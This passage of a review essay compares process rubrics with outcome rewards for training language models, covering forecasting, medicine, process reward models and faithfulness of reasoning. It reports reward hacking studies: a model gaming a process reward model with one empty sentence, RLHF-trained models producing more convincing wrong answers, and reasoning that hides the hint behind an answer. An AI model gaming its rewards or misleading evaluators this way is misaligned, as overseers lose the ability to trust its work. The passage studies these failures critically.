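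The model learns the right lesson only because the rare losses are large. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) normally also rescales wins and losses by the spread of the scores. With two attempts, this makes them all the same size, so the overconfident forecast gains on seven questions in ten and loses on three, for a net gain. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this result and leave the rescaling out. In their experiments, rescaling made the model's probabilities worse but barely changed how often its top choice was right.

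Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, add that comparable events can be rare. American presidential elections, for example, come every four years, and each has its own context. They suggest that a prediction market's price is a better training target for such an event than the outcome, because the price estimates a probability while the outcome is only yes or no. When there are many similar events, outcomes become the better target, because luck averages out and the market's errors may not. A model trained only to match the market would also struggle to forecast more accurately than the market.

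Another weakness of training on yes-or-no questions is that a model can often earn the reward without reasoning well. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest extra rewards for consistent reasoning and for answering related questions. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can also encourage reasoning that rationalises that outcome.

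For short-range questions, the delay is easier to deal with than the luck. Developers can train on events that have already resolved, provided they hide everything published after the forecast date and use only events too recent to be in the model's original training data. They can also train on live questions that resolve quickly, though neither method helps with long-range forecasts, such as one about 2060. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained a model on live questions for eight consecutive days, using the Brier score as the reward, and the model's forecasts improved on a common set of 500 questions.

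### An outcome-blind rubric for forecasting

Chai and colleagues used a rubric that does not consider outcomes. They started with Alibaba's Qwen3.6, a model with 35 billion parameters, and gave it web search and a notebook. When the model finishes a line of inquiry, it records its current probabilities, its reasons, the evidence and what it still needs to look up. The software then clears the raw search results, and the model continues from the notebook. Another model, GLM-5.2, grades each segment, meaning the research between two notebook entries, under the five headings below.

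| Heading | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Search | Queries aimed at facts that could change the forecast, and an end to searching once the results repeat |
| Evidence | Reliable, current sources about the right event, without counting copied reports as independent |
| Inference | Facts kept apart from assumptions, and serious attention to competing scenarios |
| Probability | A number based on past frequencies, a market price or worked-out scenarios, and changes in proportion to new evidence |
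| Record-keeping | Claims that the judge can trace to sources, with conflicting evidence and remaining doubts preserved |

Many of these criteria resemble the guidelines taught in the human forecasting tournament. The judge's instructions also forbid it to reward length, the number of searches, or use of the rubric's vocabulary. It may not make its own forecast or guess the outcome.

With U for a segment's average mark, and G set to 0 for a fatal fault and 1 otherwise, the reward is

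r = G × U − (1 − G).

Fatal faults include invented facts, distorted notebook entries, drifting to the wrong event or date, and probabilities that make no sense. A segment that earns 23 of the 30 available marks gets a reward of 0.77. With one invented fact, it gets −1, which is lower than the 0 given to a segment with no marks and no fatal faults. If the invented fact would otherwise add three marks, bringing the reward to 0.87, including it raises the expected reward only if the judge catches such inventions less than about 5% of the time.

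Before using this reward, the researchers taught the model the notebook format by having it imitate 4,730 example segments. They used GLM-5.2 to screen the segments for invented facts and contradictions, and did not consider whether the forecasts turned out to be right. They then used the rubric reward to train the model on 680 questions, one version with GRPO and another with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which uses a second network to predict how much reward to expect.

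### Better probabilities, but no more correct calls

The researchers tested the models on two sets of new questions. The first came from ForecastBench, which draws on prediction markets and on data series such as daily temperatures, and 229 of its questions had resolved by mid-September 2026. The second had 126 Polymarket questions, most of which resolved within days. A forecast counts as correct if the model gives the actual outcome the higher probability.

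| Version of the model | ForecastBench Brier score | Polymarket Brier score | Polymarket correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no notebook | 0.198 | 0.221 | 69.8% |
| Untrained, with notebook | not tested | 0.193 | 71.4% |
| After imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 | 77.8% |
| Then rubric reward, PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 | 77.0% |
| Then rubric reward, GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 | 77.0% |
| Market price | not reported | 0.134 | 81.7% |

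Rubric training with PPO lowered the Brier score on both sets, while the number of correct Polymarket calls went from 98 to 97. The Brier score can improve without more correct calls because it also depends on how confident the forecasts are. A forecaster who is right 77% of the time but always claims 90% confidence scores 0.194, while one who makes the same calls but claims 77% scores 0.177. The PPO model's confidence was a good guide to when it was right, and all 26 of its forecasts above 90% were correct. Better probabilities count as greater accuracy, even though the model was no better at picking the correct outcome.

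The samples are small for differences of this size. If the forecasts before and after rubric training typically differed by 20 percentage points, the method used above implies that chance alone would typically shift the comparison by about 0.012 on ForecastBench and 0.016 on Polymarket. The ForecastBench gain of 0.041 is well outside that range, but the Polymarket gain of 0.015 is within it. Both estimates would be less certain if some questions were related, such as several about the weather in the same week.

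Other runs were less consistent. On a third set, FutureX, PPO left accuracy on the simplest questions unchanged at 81.1% and barely changed it on multiple-choice questions, while GRPO improved both. Chai and colleagues also trained models without the notebook, giving each attempt a single mark for all its reasoning. PPO then left the ForecastBench score almost unchanged and reduced correct Polymarket forecasts from 69.8% to 65.1%, while GRPO improved results on both. The same rubric can evidently help or hurt, depending on the training method and on how finely the judge divides the reasoning.

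Some of the gain may have come from looking up market prices. The rubric rewards basing a probability on a market price, and the models could find prices on the web. One model first put the chance that someone would say "leprechaun" in a television episode at 4%, because the word is uncommon. It then learned that a central character was half-leprechaun, found a high price on Polymarket and raised its forecast to 95%, which proved right. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, found that hiding market prices worsened models' Brier scores by about 0.04 to 0.075, several times the effect of any training they measured. Consulting the market is sensible, but a model that learns to do so has not necessarily become better at reasoning from evidence.

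The study's largest gap is that Chai and colleagues report no version of their model trained on outcomes. Every reinforcement learning run used the rubric, so we can't tell from the results whether the rubric works better than the Brier score would have. The comparison looks feasible, because the questions they wrote for training resolved within three to seven days.

They do prove that marking each segment by rubric can give a less noisy training signal than the final outcome while pointing in the same direction on average. But the proof is about an ideal rubric, in which a segment's mark equals the change it makes to the expected final reward. This is the advantage that Du and colleagues estimated by sampling. The proof doesn't establish the second premise, that a judge who can't see the outcome can recognise this advantage. An extension of the proof covers imperfect rubrics if their errors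 are small enough. Using a hundred times as many questions would cut the random error in outcome rewards to a tenth, but it wouldn't reduce a judge's preference for the wrong kind of argument.

Rubric training also made the models write more. The average length of an attempt rose from 41,400 tokens to 47,100 with PPO and 51,500 with GRPO, although GRPO improved the Brier scores less than PPO did. On ForecastBench, the GRPO model's average confidence rose from 69.8% at its first notebook entry to 74.9% at its last, while its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183. Oskamp's psychologists had also become more confident as they read more, without becoming much more accurate. The PPO model's forecasts, however, improved during research on all three sets of questions.

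### Whether the reasoning errors mattered

Part of the case for the rubric comes from a study by Chai and colleagues. They hand-checked 150 attempts by leading models at 30 live Polymarket questions for errors such as overstating evidence or changing a probability without support. Attempts with errors reached the correct outcome about as often as attempts without them. They conclude that outcomes "cannot reveal any process error" and that developers should therefore reward the process.

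A single outcome can't reveal an error in reasoning, since a bad argument can lead to a correct forecast by luck. But over many attempts, errors that make forecasts worse should lower the share that are right. If that share really is the same with or without the errors, they did not affect the forecasts, and training a model to avoid them would produce tidier reasoning and the same forecasts. On this reading, the finding is evidence against the link between sound reasoning and accuracy.

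The data are too limited to choose between these interpretations. With 150 attempts at only 30 questions, a real difference of ten percentage points could easily be missed. Counting correct calls would also miss an error that moved a forecast from 60% to 85%, because the forecast would still favour the same side. Brier scores improved after rubric training, which suggests that some errors may make forecasts worse in this way, though training changed much more than the errors.

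Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WORLDREASONER*, tested a related question by having models reason more explicitly. They asked six models to predict, as of a past date, events that had since resolved, and hid everything published after that date. In some conditions the model also had to build a causal graph, a diagram of dated events with arrows showing how each might lead to the next or to the outcome. After excluding questions whose answers a model might have known from its training data, they had 525 model-question pairs.

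| | Without a graph | With a graph |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 58.7% right | 56.6% right |
| Search | 68.8% right | 64.4% right |

Searching for evidence raised accuracy by about ten points, but building a graph did not raise it. With search, all six models did worse when they built a graph. Gemini 3 Pro lost only one point, while GPT-5.4 lost nine. Without search, three models did better with a graph and three did worse. The researchers did not train the models to build better graphs, so this tested elaborate reasoning rather than the effect of rewarding it.

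To judge the graphs, the researchers had AI agents build a reference graph for each question after the event, then checked how many of its five most important events the model's graph included. Models that searched and built graphs included 10.8% of these events when their forecasts were right and 8.0% when they were wrong. Their sources also overlapped more with the reference graph's sources when their forecasts were right (62.6%) than when they were wrong (48.0%). When models searched without building a graph, the overlap was nearly the same for right and wrong forecasts (63.7% and 61.5%).

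This is some evidence that well-grounded reasoning is associated with accuracy, but hindsight may explain part of the association. A graph built after the answer is known will tend to contain the events that led to that answer. A model that predicted the opposite will have listed more events pointing the other way, so it will recover fewer key events even if it reasoned just as carefully. The reference graphs also contain mistakes. Human annotators accepted 68% of the 492 events they checked, and rejected many because the cited source did not support the event or the date was wrong.

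Chi and colleagues suggest that the graphs helped models identify events but did not help them weigh those events against each other or turn them into a probability. Einhorn's doctors had the same difficulty combining their observations of biopsies. A rubric that gives most of its marks for finding and organising evidence could therefore improve the part of forecasting that models already do fairly well. The rubric used by Chai and colleagues has a heading for probability, but a judge who doesn't know the outcome can only assess whether the number seems reasonable given the evidence.

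### Forecasters trained on outcomes alone

Rewarding outcomes works despite the noise. In 2025, a team led by Benjamin Turtel trained a 14-billion-parameter model on resolved Polymarket questions. Lee and colleagues report that its Brier score improved from 0.214 to about 0.197, matching OpenAI's much larger o1. In a 2026 follow-up, *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues improved the Brier score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 27% and halved its calibration error, the average gap between its stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The trained model also outperformed a Qwen3 model seven times its size.

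In a cleaner test, the August 2026 study *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* trained the same model on 7,076 questions with five different outcome rewards, none of which depended on the reasoning. All five improved the Brier score on 965 new questions. The Brier reward lowered the score from 0.186 to 0.165 and cut calibration error by about half. The model improved only slightly at ranking events that happened above events that didn't, from 0.725 to 0.751 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the improvement was therefore in calibration, as it probably was with the rubric.

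Of the five versions, the one that wrote the most averaged 2,692 tokens per forecast and had the worst Brier score, 0.173. The one that wrote the least averaged 363 tokens and scored 0.168. A reader who took longer reasoning as a sign of care would have preferred the less accurate of these two.

Those models were given their evidence, whereas the model in *AlphaBet* searched for its own. It forecast each event on several dates before the event resolved, so each outcome could provide several training examples, with different evidence available on each date. Training improved the model's probabilities, and its top choice was correct more often. The table compares the same models before and after training. *AlphaBet*'s Brier scores are much higher than the others because its questions can have more than two possible answers, and the score adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome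 for all of them.

| Training and test | Reward | Brier score | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai and colleagues (PPO), ForecastBench | Rubric | 0.192 → 0.151 | not reported |
| Chai and colleagues (PPO), Polymarket | Rubric | 0.162 → 0.147 | 77.8% → 77.0% |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* | Outcome | 0.186 → 0.165 | not reported |
| Ye and colleagues, Forecast-Dojo | Outcome | 0.731 → 0.626 | 41.6% → 50.5% |
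| Ye and colleagues, FutureX | Outcome | 0.612 → 0.528 | 51.3% → 57.9% |

The gains are broadly similar in size, but the models, questions and starting points differ too much to rank the rewards. Chai and colleagues also measured their gains relative to a model that imitation training had already improved. Still, the table shows that outcome rewards are a serious alternative, so an improvement after rubric training isn't enough reason to prefer the rubric.

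Afifi and colleagues trained the closest counterpart to Chai's model. They started with Qwen3.5, an earlier model of the same size, let it run its own searches, and rewarded it by Brier score on 2,113 Polymarket questions. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and its searches per question fell from 3.8 to 2.25. A judge who rewarded thorough research might well have discouraged the drop in searches.

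The researchers emphasise that the trained model finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, scoring 0.254 against 0.256 on 265 questions, where lower is better. The lead is too small to mean anything, and both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. The test was unusually hard because the researchers hid market prices and excluded questions on which the market was nearly certain. When models could see the prices, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's 0.189.

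Evidence quality seems to matter as much for training as it did in *WORLDREASONER*. Afifi and colleagues describe an experiment by Jeen and colleagues (2026) in which outcome training raised a model's tournament score by about seven points when the model had research to work from, but by only about three when it did not.

### A medical rubric added to a reward for right answers

Medicine has long taught practitioners how to reason from evidence. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) turned the principles of evidence-based medicine into a rubric with five headings: ask a clear clinical question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient, and assess the decision. They started with 26 yes-or-no criteria and reduced them to 15 by merging those that overlapped, removing those that nearly every answer passed or failed, and having a medical expert edit the result. An AI judge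 applied the relevant criteria to each step as the model searched for information and answered exam-style questions.

The rubric marks were always added to a reward for the right answer. This resembles the hybrid group in the human forecasting tournament, whose members were held accountable for both process and accuracy. The exam questions also have answer keys, so outcomes are available immediately and are reliable.

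Accuracy rose along with the rubric scores. Across seven medical tests, a 1.7-billion-parameter model answered an average of 41.0% of questions correctly after training on answers alone and 47.8% when rubric scores were added. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the figures were 56.5% and 61.2%. The larger model gained most on medical calculations, where it rose from 39.0% to 56.5%, but it fell from 66.1% to 63.5% on one test of health knowledge.

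The rubric helped much more when the researchers marked each step than when they gave one mark to the whole attempt. With a single mark, the two models scored 41.5% and 56.8%, almost the same as with the answer reward alone. Zhang and colleagues explain that a single mark credits or blames an early search for how well the model appraises evidence several steps later, which the search barely affects. Xie and colleagues had found a similar advantage for step marks in mathematics.

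The benefit was also smaller for models that had first been trained to imitate correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1. After this training, the smaller model scored 46.0% with the answer reward and 47.1% with step marks added, and the larger one scored 57.4% and 59.5%. The rubric may partly teach weak models habits they could also learn by imitation, which would make it less useful for models that already have them.

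Models with similar reasoning scores can differ substantially in accuracy. The trained 4-billion-parameter model averaged 50.7 out of 100 on the rubric, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51.3. On the medical tests, however, DeepSeek-R1 answered 74.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 61.2% for the smaller model, presumably because DeepSeek-R1 knows more medicine.

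## How training can separate good-looking reasoning from correct answers

As the medical models showed, scores for reasoning only partly track whether an answer is right, and training on those scores can weaken the link further. A model may learn to get higher scores without reasoning any better. It may also learn to write better reasoning but reach its answers some other way.

### How much accuracy a weak correlation buys

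The simplest way to use an evaluator is to have a model make several attempts at a question and keep the one with the highest rating. Express ratings and accuracy in standard deviations above or below their averages, and let r be the correlation between them. An attempt rated z above average then has an expected accuracy r × z above average. With n attempts,

expected gain in accuracy = r × E[highest of n standard normals],

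where a standard normal is a random draw from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 such draws is about 1.77 on average. The table applies the formula to correlations from the human forecasting tournament.

| Best of 16, chosen by | What increases | Correlation | Expected gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | Accuracy | 0.07 | 0.12 |
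| Composite of markers | Accuracy | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Human ratings | Length | 0.62 | 1.1 |

Choosing by human ratings therefore increases length almost nine times as much as accuracy. Collecting more attempts is an inefficient way to improve on this, because the expected highest rating grows slowly with the number of attempts. Doubling the gain from 16 attempts would take nearly 3,000.

The formula assumes that ratings follow a bell curve, that the attempts are independent, and that accuracy rises in a straight line with the rating. The last assumption is doubtful because, in the tournament, higher human ratings went with better forecasts only among the lowest-rated third of explanations. The best of 16 attempts would nearly always come from the top third, so 0.12 is probably too high. The correlations also come from comparing hundreds of people, whereas 16 attempts by one model at one question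 may differ less in skill. But luck accounts for most of the spread in single Brier scores, so 0.12 standard deviations could still be a worthwhile share of the differences in skill.

### Why training can change the correlation

Training alters how ratings relate to accuracy because it changes what the model writes. Choosing among the 16 attempts does not alter this relationship, because the model wrote them all before anyone rated them.

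Suppose a model properly checks its working in 30% of its attempts, and writes "let me verify this" in those attempts only. Attempts with a check are right 80% of the time and the others 60%, so overall accuracy is 66%. An evaluator who keeps only the attempts containing the phrase raises accuracy to 80%. Now suppose a developer trains the model to get high marks from an evaluator who favours the phrase. The model could learn to check every time, which might bring accuracy to 80%. It could also learn to write the phrase every time but still check only 30% of the time. Accuracy would then stay at 66%, and the phrase would no longer distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Both models would get the same marks, and learning to write the phrase is probably easier than learning to check every time.

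This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people make it a target. But the correlation doesn't have to fall. If training made every attempt equally long, for example, differences in length could no longer distract the evaluator from better signs of accuracy.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

The best-known experiment on this used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers usually train a reward model to predict what people will approve of, then use its scores to train a language model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to choose between two answers to each question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They trained a second model to write programs, and based its reward on whether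 the programs passed the two easiest tests for each problem, because the human evaluators tended to write only a few simple tests.

Wen and colleagues then paid 45 people to judge the outputs, and paid more for correct verdicts. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | After |
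|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, human verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general human preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' work more often, but it was rarely more correct. The question-answering model had learned to invent more believable evidence and to stop contradicting itself. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

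Part of this result came from faults in the setup. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code for their ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, more than 85% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never received the passages. In their replication, the trained model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

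They then reran one of the three settings with a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning, and gave both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was gaming the reward. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings. They still think that training on human feedback can encourage models to mislead.

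The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. It is more relevant to tasks where the model can't work out the answer and the evaluator can't check it, because training can then improve little except how convincing the argument is. A judge who scores a forecast for 2060 without knowing the outcome is in much the same position as that evaluator.

### AI judges and fluent reasoning

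In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) tested whether AI judges do better when they can read the reasoning behind an answer. In one test, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. Each judge marked the answers right or wrong, once from the answer alone and once with the reasoning. The table converts their results into shares of the wrong answers and of the right ones.

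| Judge | Wrong answers accepted: answer alone → with reasoning | Right answers rejected: answer alone → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% |

The weakest judge became almost useless as a source of reward when it could see the reasoning, because it accepted 96% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones. In one case, the model placed a song on the wrong album, misidentified the woman in the song's video, and gave a plausible story about her that was coherent if the reader accepted how it began.

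Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much stricter. Its verdicts were correct more often (84.0% of the time, up from 75.8%), partly because most of the answers were wrong, which favors a strict judge. But the gap between the shares of right and wrong answers it accepted narrowed from 62 percentage points to 48. When a reward compares several attempts at a question, a narrower gap means a weaker push towards right answers.

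Even the stronger judges became more likely to accept wrong answers after reading reasoning by DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable writer than Qwen3-8B. In another test, when Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant facts into the reasoning, nearly every judge became more likely to mark the same answer wrong. Newer judges may be more discerning, but the models they evaluate also write more fluently.

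### Process reward models that a model can satisfy with style

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score highly with each of two process reward models, whereas Tu's experiment did not train a model on its judges' scores. They trained a small Qwen2.5 model (1.5 billion parameters) on competition problems from the 2024 AIME, and the reward came entirely from the process reward model.

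One process reward model, from the Chinese company Skywork, estimates the chance of success at each step, and the reward was its estimate at the last step. During training, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The other, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is designed to detect the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest score of any step. This reward reached 1.0 within 100 rounds of training, and accuracy dropped to zero. The model being trained had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which scored well because it contains no mathematical mistake.

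The reward formula encourages this outcome because it takes a minimum, which each further claim can lower but never raise. OpenAI's labellers had marked whether each step made progress as well as whether it was correct, which would count against such an empty opening.

To find out what the Skywork model was rewarding, Tiwari and colleagues had an AI rephrase the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average reward rose from 0.246 to 0.641 with training, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. Wording therefore accounted for 0.169 (43%) of the 0.395 gain. The rest survived rephrasing, but almost none of the trained model's answers were right, so it doesn't show that the reasoning improved.

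An ordinary test would probably have missed this weakness. When the researchers reworded existing solutions that had not been optimized to score well on a reward model, the scores from a larger version of the Skywork model changed by only 0.02 on average. Wording had little effect on scores for the kind of solutions a test would likely include, but training produced a different kind.

This was a hard test because the small model could hardly ever solve AIME problems, so it had few good solutions to build on, and the reward didn't depend on the answer at all. Most of the successful step rewards in mathematics were added to a reward for the right answer, but combining the two doesn't guarantee success either. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes trying many process rewards on algebra and logic problems, some combined with outcome rewards and some based on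 an AI judge's marks. None provided a useful training signal at any of three model sizes.

### A reward for writing more lines

Rewarding the form of reasoning can still improve answers. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had an AI model write 50 small reward programs. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each program in turn on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems. They also always used three fixed rewards, one for the right answer and two for putting the reasoning and answer in the required tags.

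The best of the 50 rewards counted lines of reasoning without checking whether any were true. It gave 3 points for three or more lines, 2 for two, 1 for one, and −1 if the reasoning section was missing. Accuracy was 64.9% with this reward added, compared with 43.8% for the three fixed rewards alone.

The obvious way to exploit such a reward is to pad the solution. The trained model wrote about six lines per problem, twice as many as it needed for full marks. Its correct solutions averaged 6.5 lines and its wrong ones 5.5, and more of the lines in correct solutions contained arithmetic (63% against 51%). The model was evidently not just padding, although Ahmadi and colleagues accept that this check can't rule out subtler ways to exploit the reward.

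Formatting may explain some of the gain. An answer counted as wrong unless it appeared inside the right tags. For one combination of rewards, accepting answers anywhere in the text raised accuracy from 58.5% to 67.7%. Ahmadi and colleagues give no such figure for the baseline, so it may have solved more than 43.8% of the problems. They also used the same 1,319 questions to choose the best of the 50 rewards and to report its accuracy, which slightly favours the chosen reward.

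The study offers only limited support for rewarding form in general. The three highest-ranked rewards all concerned the structure of the reasoning, and they outscored the two in the top ten that concerned only the result. Ahmadi and colleagues call this comparison of three rewards with two merely suggestive. Three other rewards ruined the model, even with the reward for right answers still in place:

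- A bonus for right answers with very short reasoning led the model to write almost nothing and guess. Accuracy was 3.0%.
- A penalty for mentioning the correct answer in the reasoning taught it to avoid the correct number, and then to guess. Accuracy was 5.5%.
- A reward for keeping the reasoning between 100 and 400 characters made it stop partway through longer problems. Accuracy was 9.4%.

Someone writing a rubric might find each of these rules sensible. The line-count rule may have worked because arithmetic problems often take several written steps and because the reward for right answers trained the model to put useful calculations on the extra lines.

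### Whether the trace produces the answer

Extra reasoning steps can improve an answer only if the model uses them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes from a question to an answer, one through the reasoning trace and one that bypasses it. A trace is *sufficient* if it contains enough to determine the answer, and *necessary* if changing it would change the answer. If a student copies an answer from the back of the book and then writes out a perfect solution, that solution is sufficient but not necessary.

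*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) points out that a model that uses its written reasoning may also use reasoning it never writes down.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned both properties into measurements. For *causal importance of reasoning* (CIR), they cut a trace off after each token and make the model answer at once. Write pₖ for the probability that it gives its eventual answer after k tokens, and p_T for the probability after the whole trace of T tokens. Then

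CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For two yes-or-no probabilities, measured in bits, it ranges from 0 when they are equal to 1 when one is 0% and the other is 100%. Suppose the model gives its eventual answer a 10% chance throughout the first nine tenths of the trace and a 95% chance at the end. The divergence is 0.62, so CIR is about 0.9 × 0.62 = 0.56. If the model gives the answer a 95% chance from start to end, CIR is 0.

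CIR also depends on when the model settles on its answer. If it goes from 10% to 95% halfway through and spends the rest of the trace checking, CIR is only 0.31, even though the first half was just as important. A low score can therefore mean either that the model ignored its reasoning or that it checked its work at length.

To measure *sufficiency of reasoning* (SR), a second model reads the trace with the stated answer removed and infers the answer, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if it reaches the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues call this a permissive test because a trace can pass even if it omits some necessary steps.

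Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the answers. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. The researchers then trained the model to answer without any reasoning. On puzzles where both measures had ended below 0.15, training without reasoning gave higher accuracy, by about five points on average. On puzzles where either measure had ended high, training with reasoning did better by 18 points. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number-placing puzzle ended up writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

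Rewarding the reasoning, under any rubric, could not have improved accuracy much on the puzzles where the trace did not affect the answer, unless training also led the model to start using what it wrote.

### Rewarding a model for relying on its reasoning

Yu and colleagues tried to bring about that change by adding each measure to the reward for a right answer:

reward = score for the answer + α × SR, or score for the answer + β × CIR.

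With α or β set to 1, rewarding either measure improved both. Final accuracy was about the same as with the answer reward alone. Three more training runs with the CIR reward gave a similar result, although the model trained only on answers improved faster at first. The extra rewards did not reliably help on puzzles the model could hardly solve to begin with.

A model can rely more on its reasoning without reasoning better. In one puzzle, the task is to find the fewest swaps that would make the digits of 11111000000 alternate, and the correct answer is three. The model trained with SR considered two target patterns, got ten swaps for each, and concluded that the answer was −1 because the two numbers were equal. SR requires only that a reader can recover the model's answer from the trace, and a reader could easily do that here.

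Showing the model good reasoning had a larger effect. For eight of the puzzles with low scores, the researchers first trained it to imitate up to 512 traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, without the answers, and then rewarded right answers as before. CIR rose to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.75, and accuracy reached roughly 50% to 63%, compared with about 30% without the imitation stage. But the traces also demonstrate how to solve the puzzles, so this doesn't show that greater reliance on reasoning caused the gain. Nwadike and colleagues cite other work that trained models to write steps that influence their answers and reported gains on GSM8K. Whether such training improves accuracy probably depends on the quality of the steps the model learns to rely on.

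### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Yu and colleagues also trained the model on hard problems from MATH. In one, the task is to find the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. After training, the model described a triangle with the wrong corners, a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and still got 4.5. An evaluator who graded the geometry would have failed this response despite its correct answer, though the coordinates and area formula might have impressed another evaluator enough to praise the faulty reasoning.

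Besides scrambling traces, Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces taken from different problems. None of the traces the model wrote was valid, yet it correctly answered 82% of new problems that were no longer than those in training. It solved nearly every problem with up to four operations but only 20% of those with 15 operations, where always answering zero would score about 15%. The model could evidently do short calculations, but not long ones, without relying on the content of its trace. Accuracy on 15-operation problems also fell, from 98.8% to 74.9%, when the researchers scrambled a larger part of each training trace.

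In the maze experiments in *Beyond Semantics*, models trained on traces that had nothing to do with their mazes performed about as well as models trained on correct traces, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Unrelated text may help for reasons a reader can't see, and how much it helps seems to depend on the task.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out what led to its answer. Du and colleagues describe experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which researchers added a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. Models often switched to the suggested answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. A judge grading that reasoning would be scoring an argument for B that had little to do with why the model chose it. If the hints were usually right, accuracy could rise along with the reasoning scores during training, then fall when the hints were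 removed.

### Harder problems make the trace matter more

Du and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies that found a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs that reasoning to perform well. This is consistent with the hint experiments, because a model can use a hint without working anything out, but is less able to skip the reasoning when a problem requires many dependent steps.

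Several measurements fit this reply. Puduppully's model needed a relevant trace on all but short problems. When Yu and colleagues trained on hard MATH problems and rewarded only right answers, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Du and colleagues defined a consequential step as one that changed the chance of reaching the model's final answer by more than ten percentage points. Solutions to AIME problems almost always contained at least one such step, more often than solutions to easier problems did.

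Du and colleagues also found that when a model was allowed to reason at greater length, the share of its attempts that were already likely to succeed at the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They take this to mean that the model had effectively solved more problems before it began to write. But they estimated the chance of success by letting the model continue reasoning from that first step, so a high estimate could just mean that the model reliably works out the answer along the way. Yu's method, which makes the model answer immediately, tests more directly whether it already had the answer.

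A model working on a hard problem therefore probably does depend on what it writes, which supports the fourth premise, but the writing can still be invalid. On Puduppully's arithmetic problems, invalid traces behind correct answers became much more common as problems grew longer than those in training.

An evaluator who wants to reward the useful parts of such a trace also has to find them. Du and colleagues asked AI judges to pick out the consequential steps from the text. The more capable judges beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. A model trained for the task did fairly well on attempts that ended in a wrong answer, but it missed most of what a perfect judge could have found on attempts that ended in a right one.

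## Choosing between oversight of reasoning and oversight of results

A developer may have other reasons to supervise reasoning even if an evaluator can't reliably identify the steps that lead to right answers. A system rewarded for results may reach them by methods its overseer would have forbidden. People who must act on an answer may want to check it first, and for some questions no result will arrive in time to be useful. Supervising reasoning could help with any of these problems and still make the answers less accurate, so a developer has to weigh each benefit against the possible loss of accuracy.

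### Approving steps in advance

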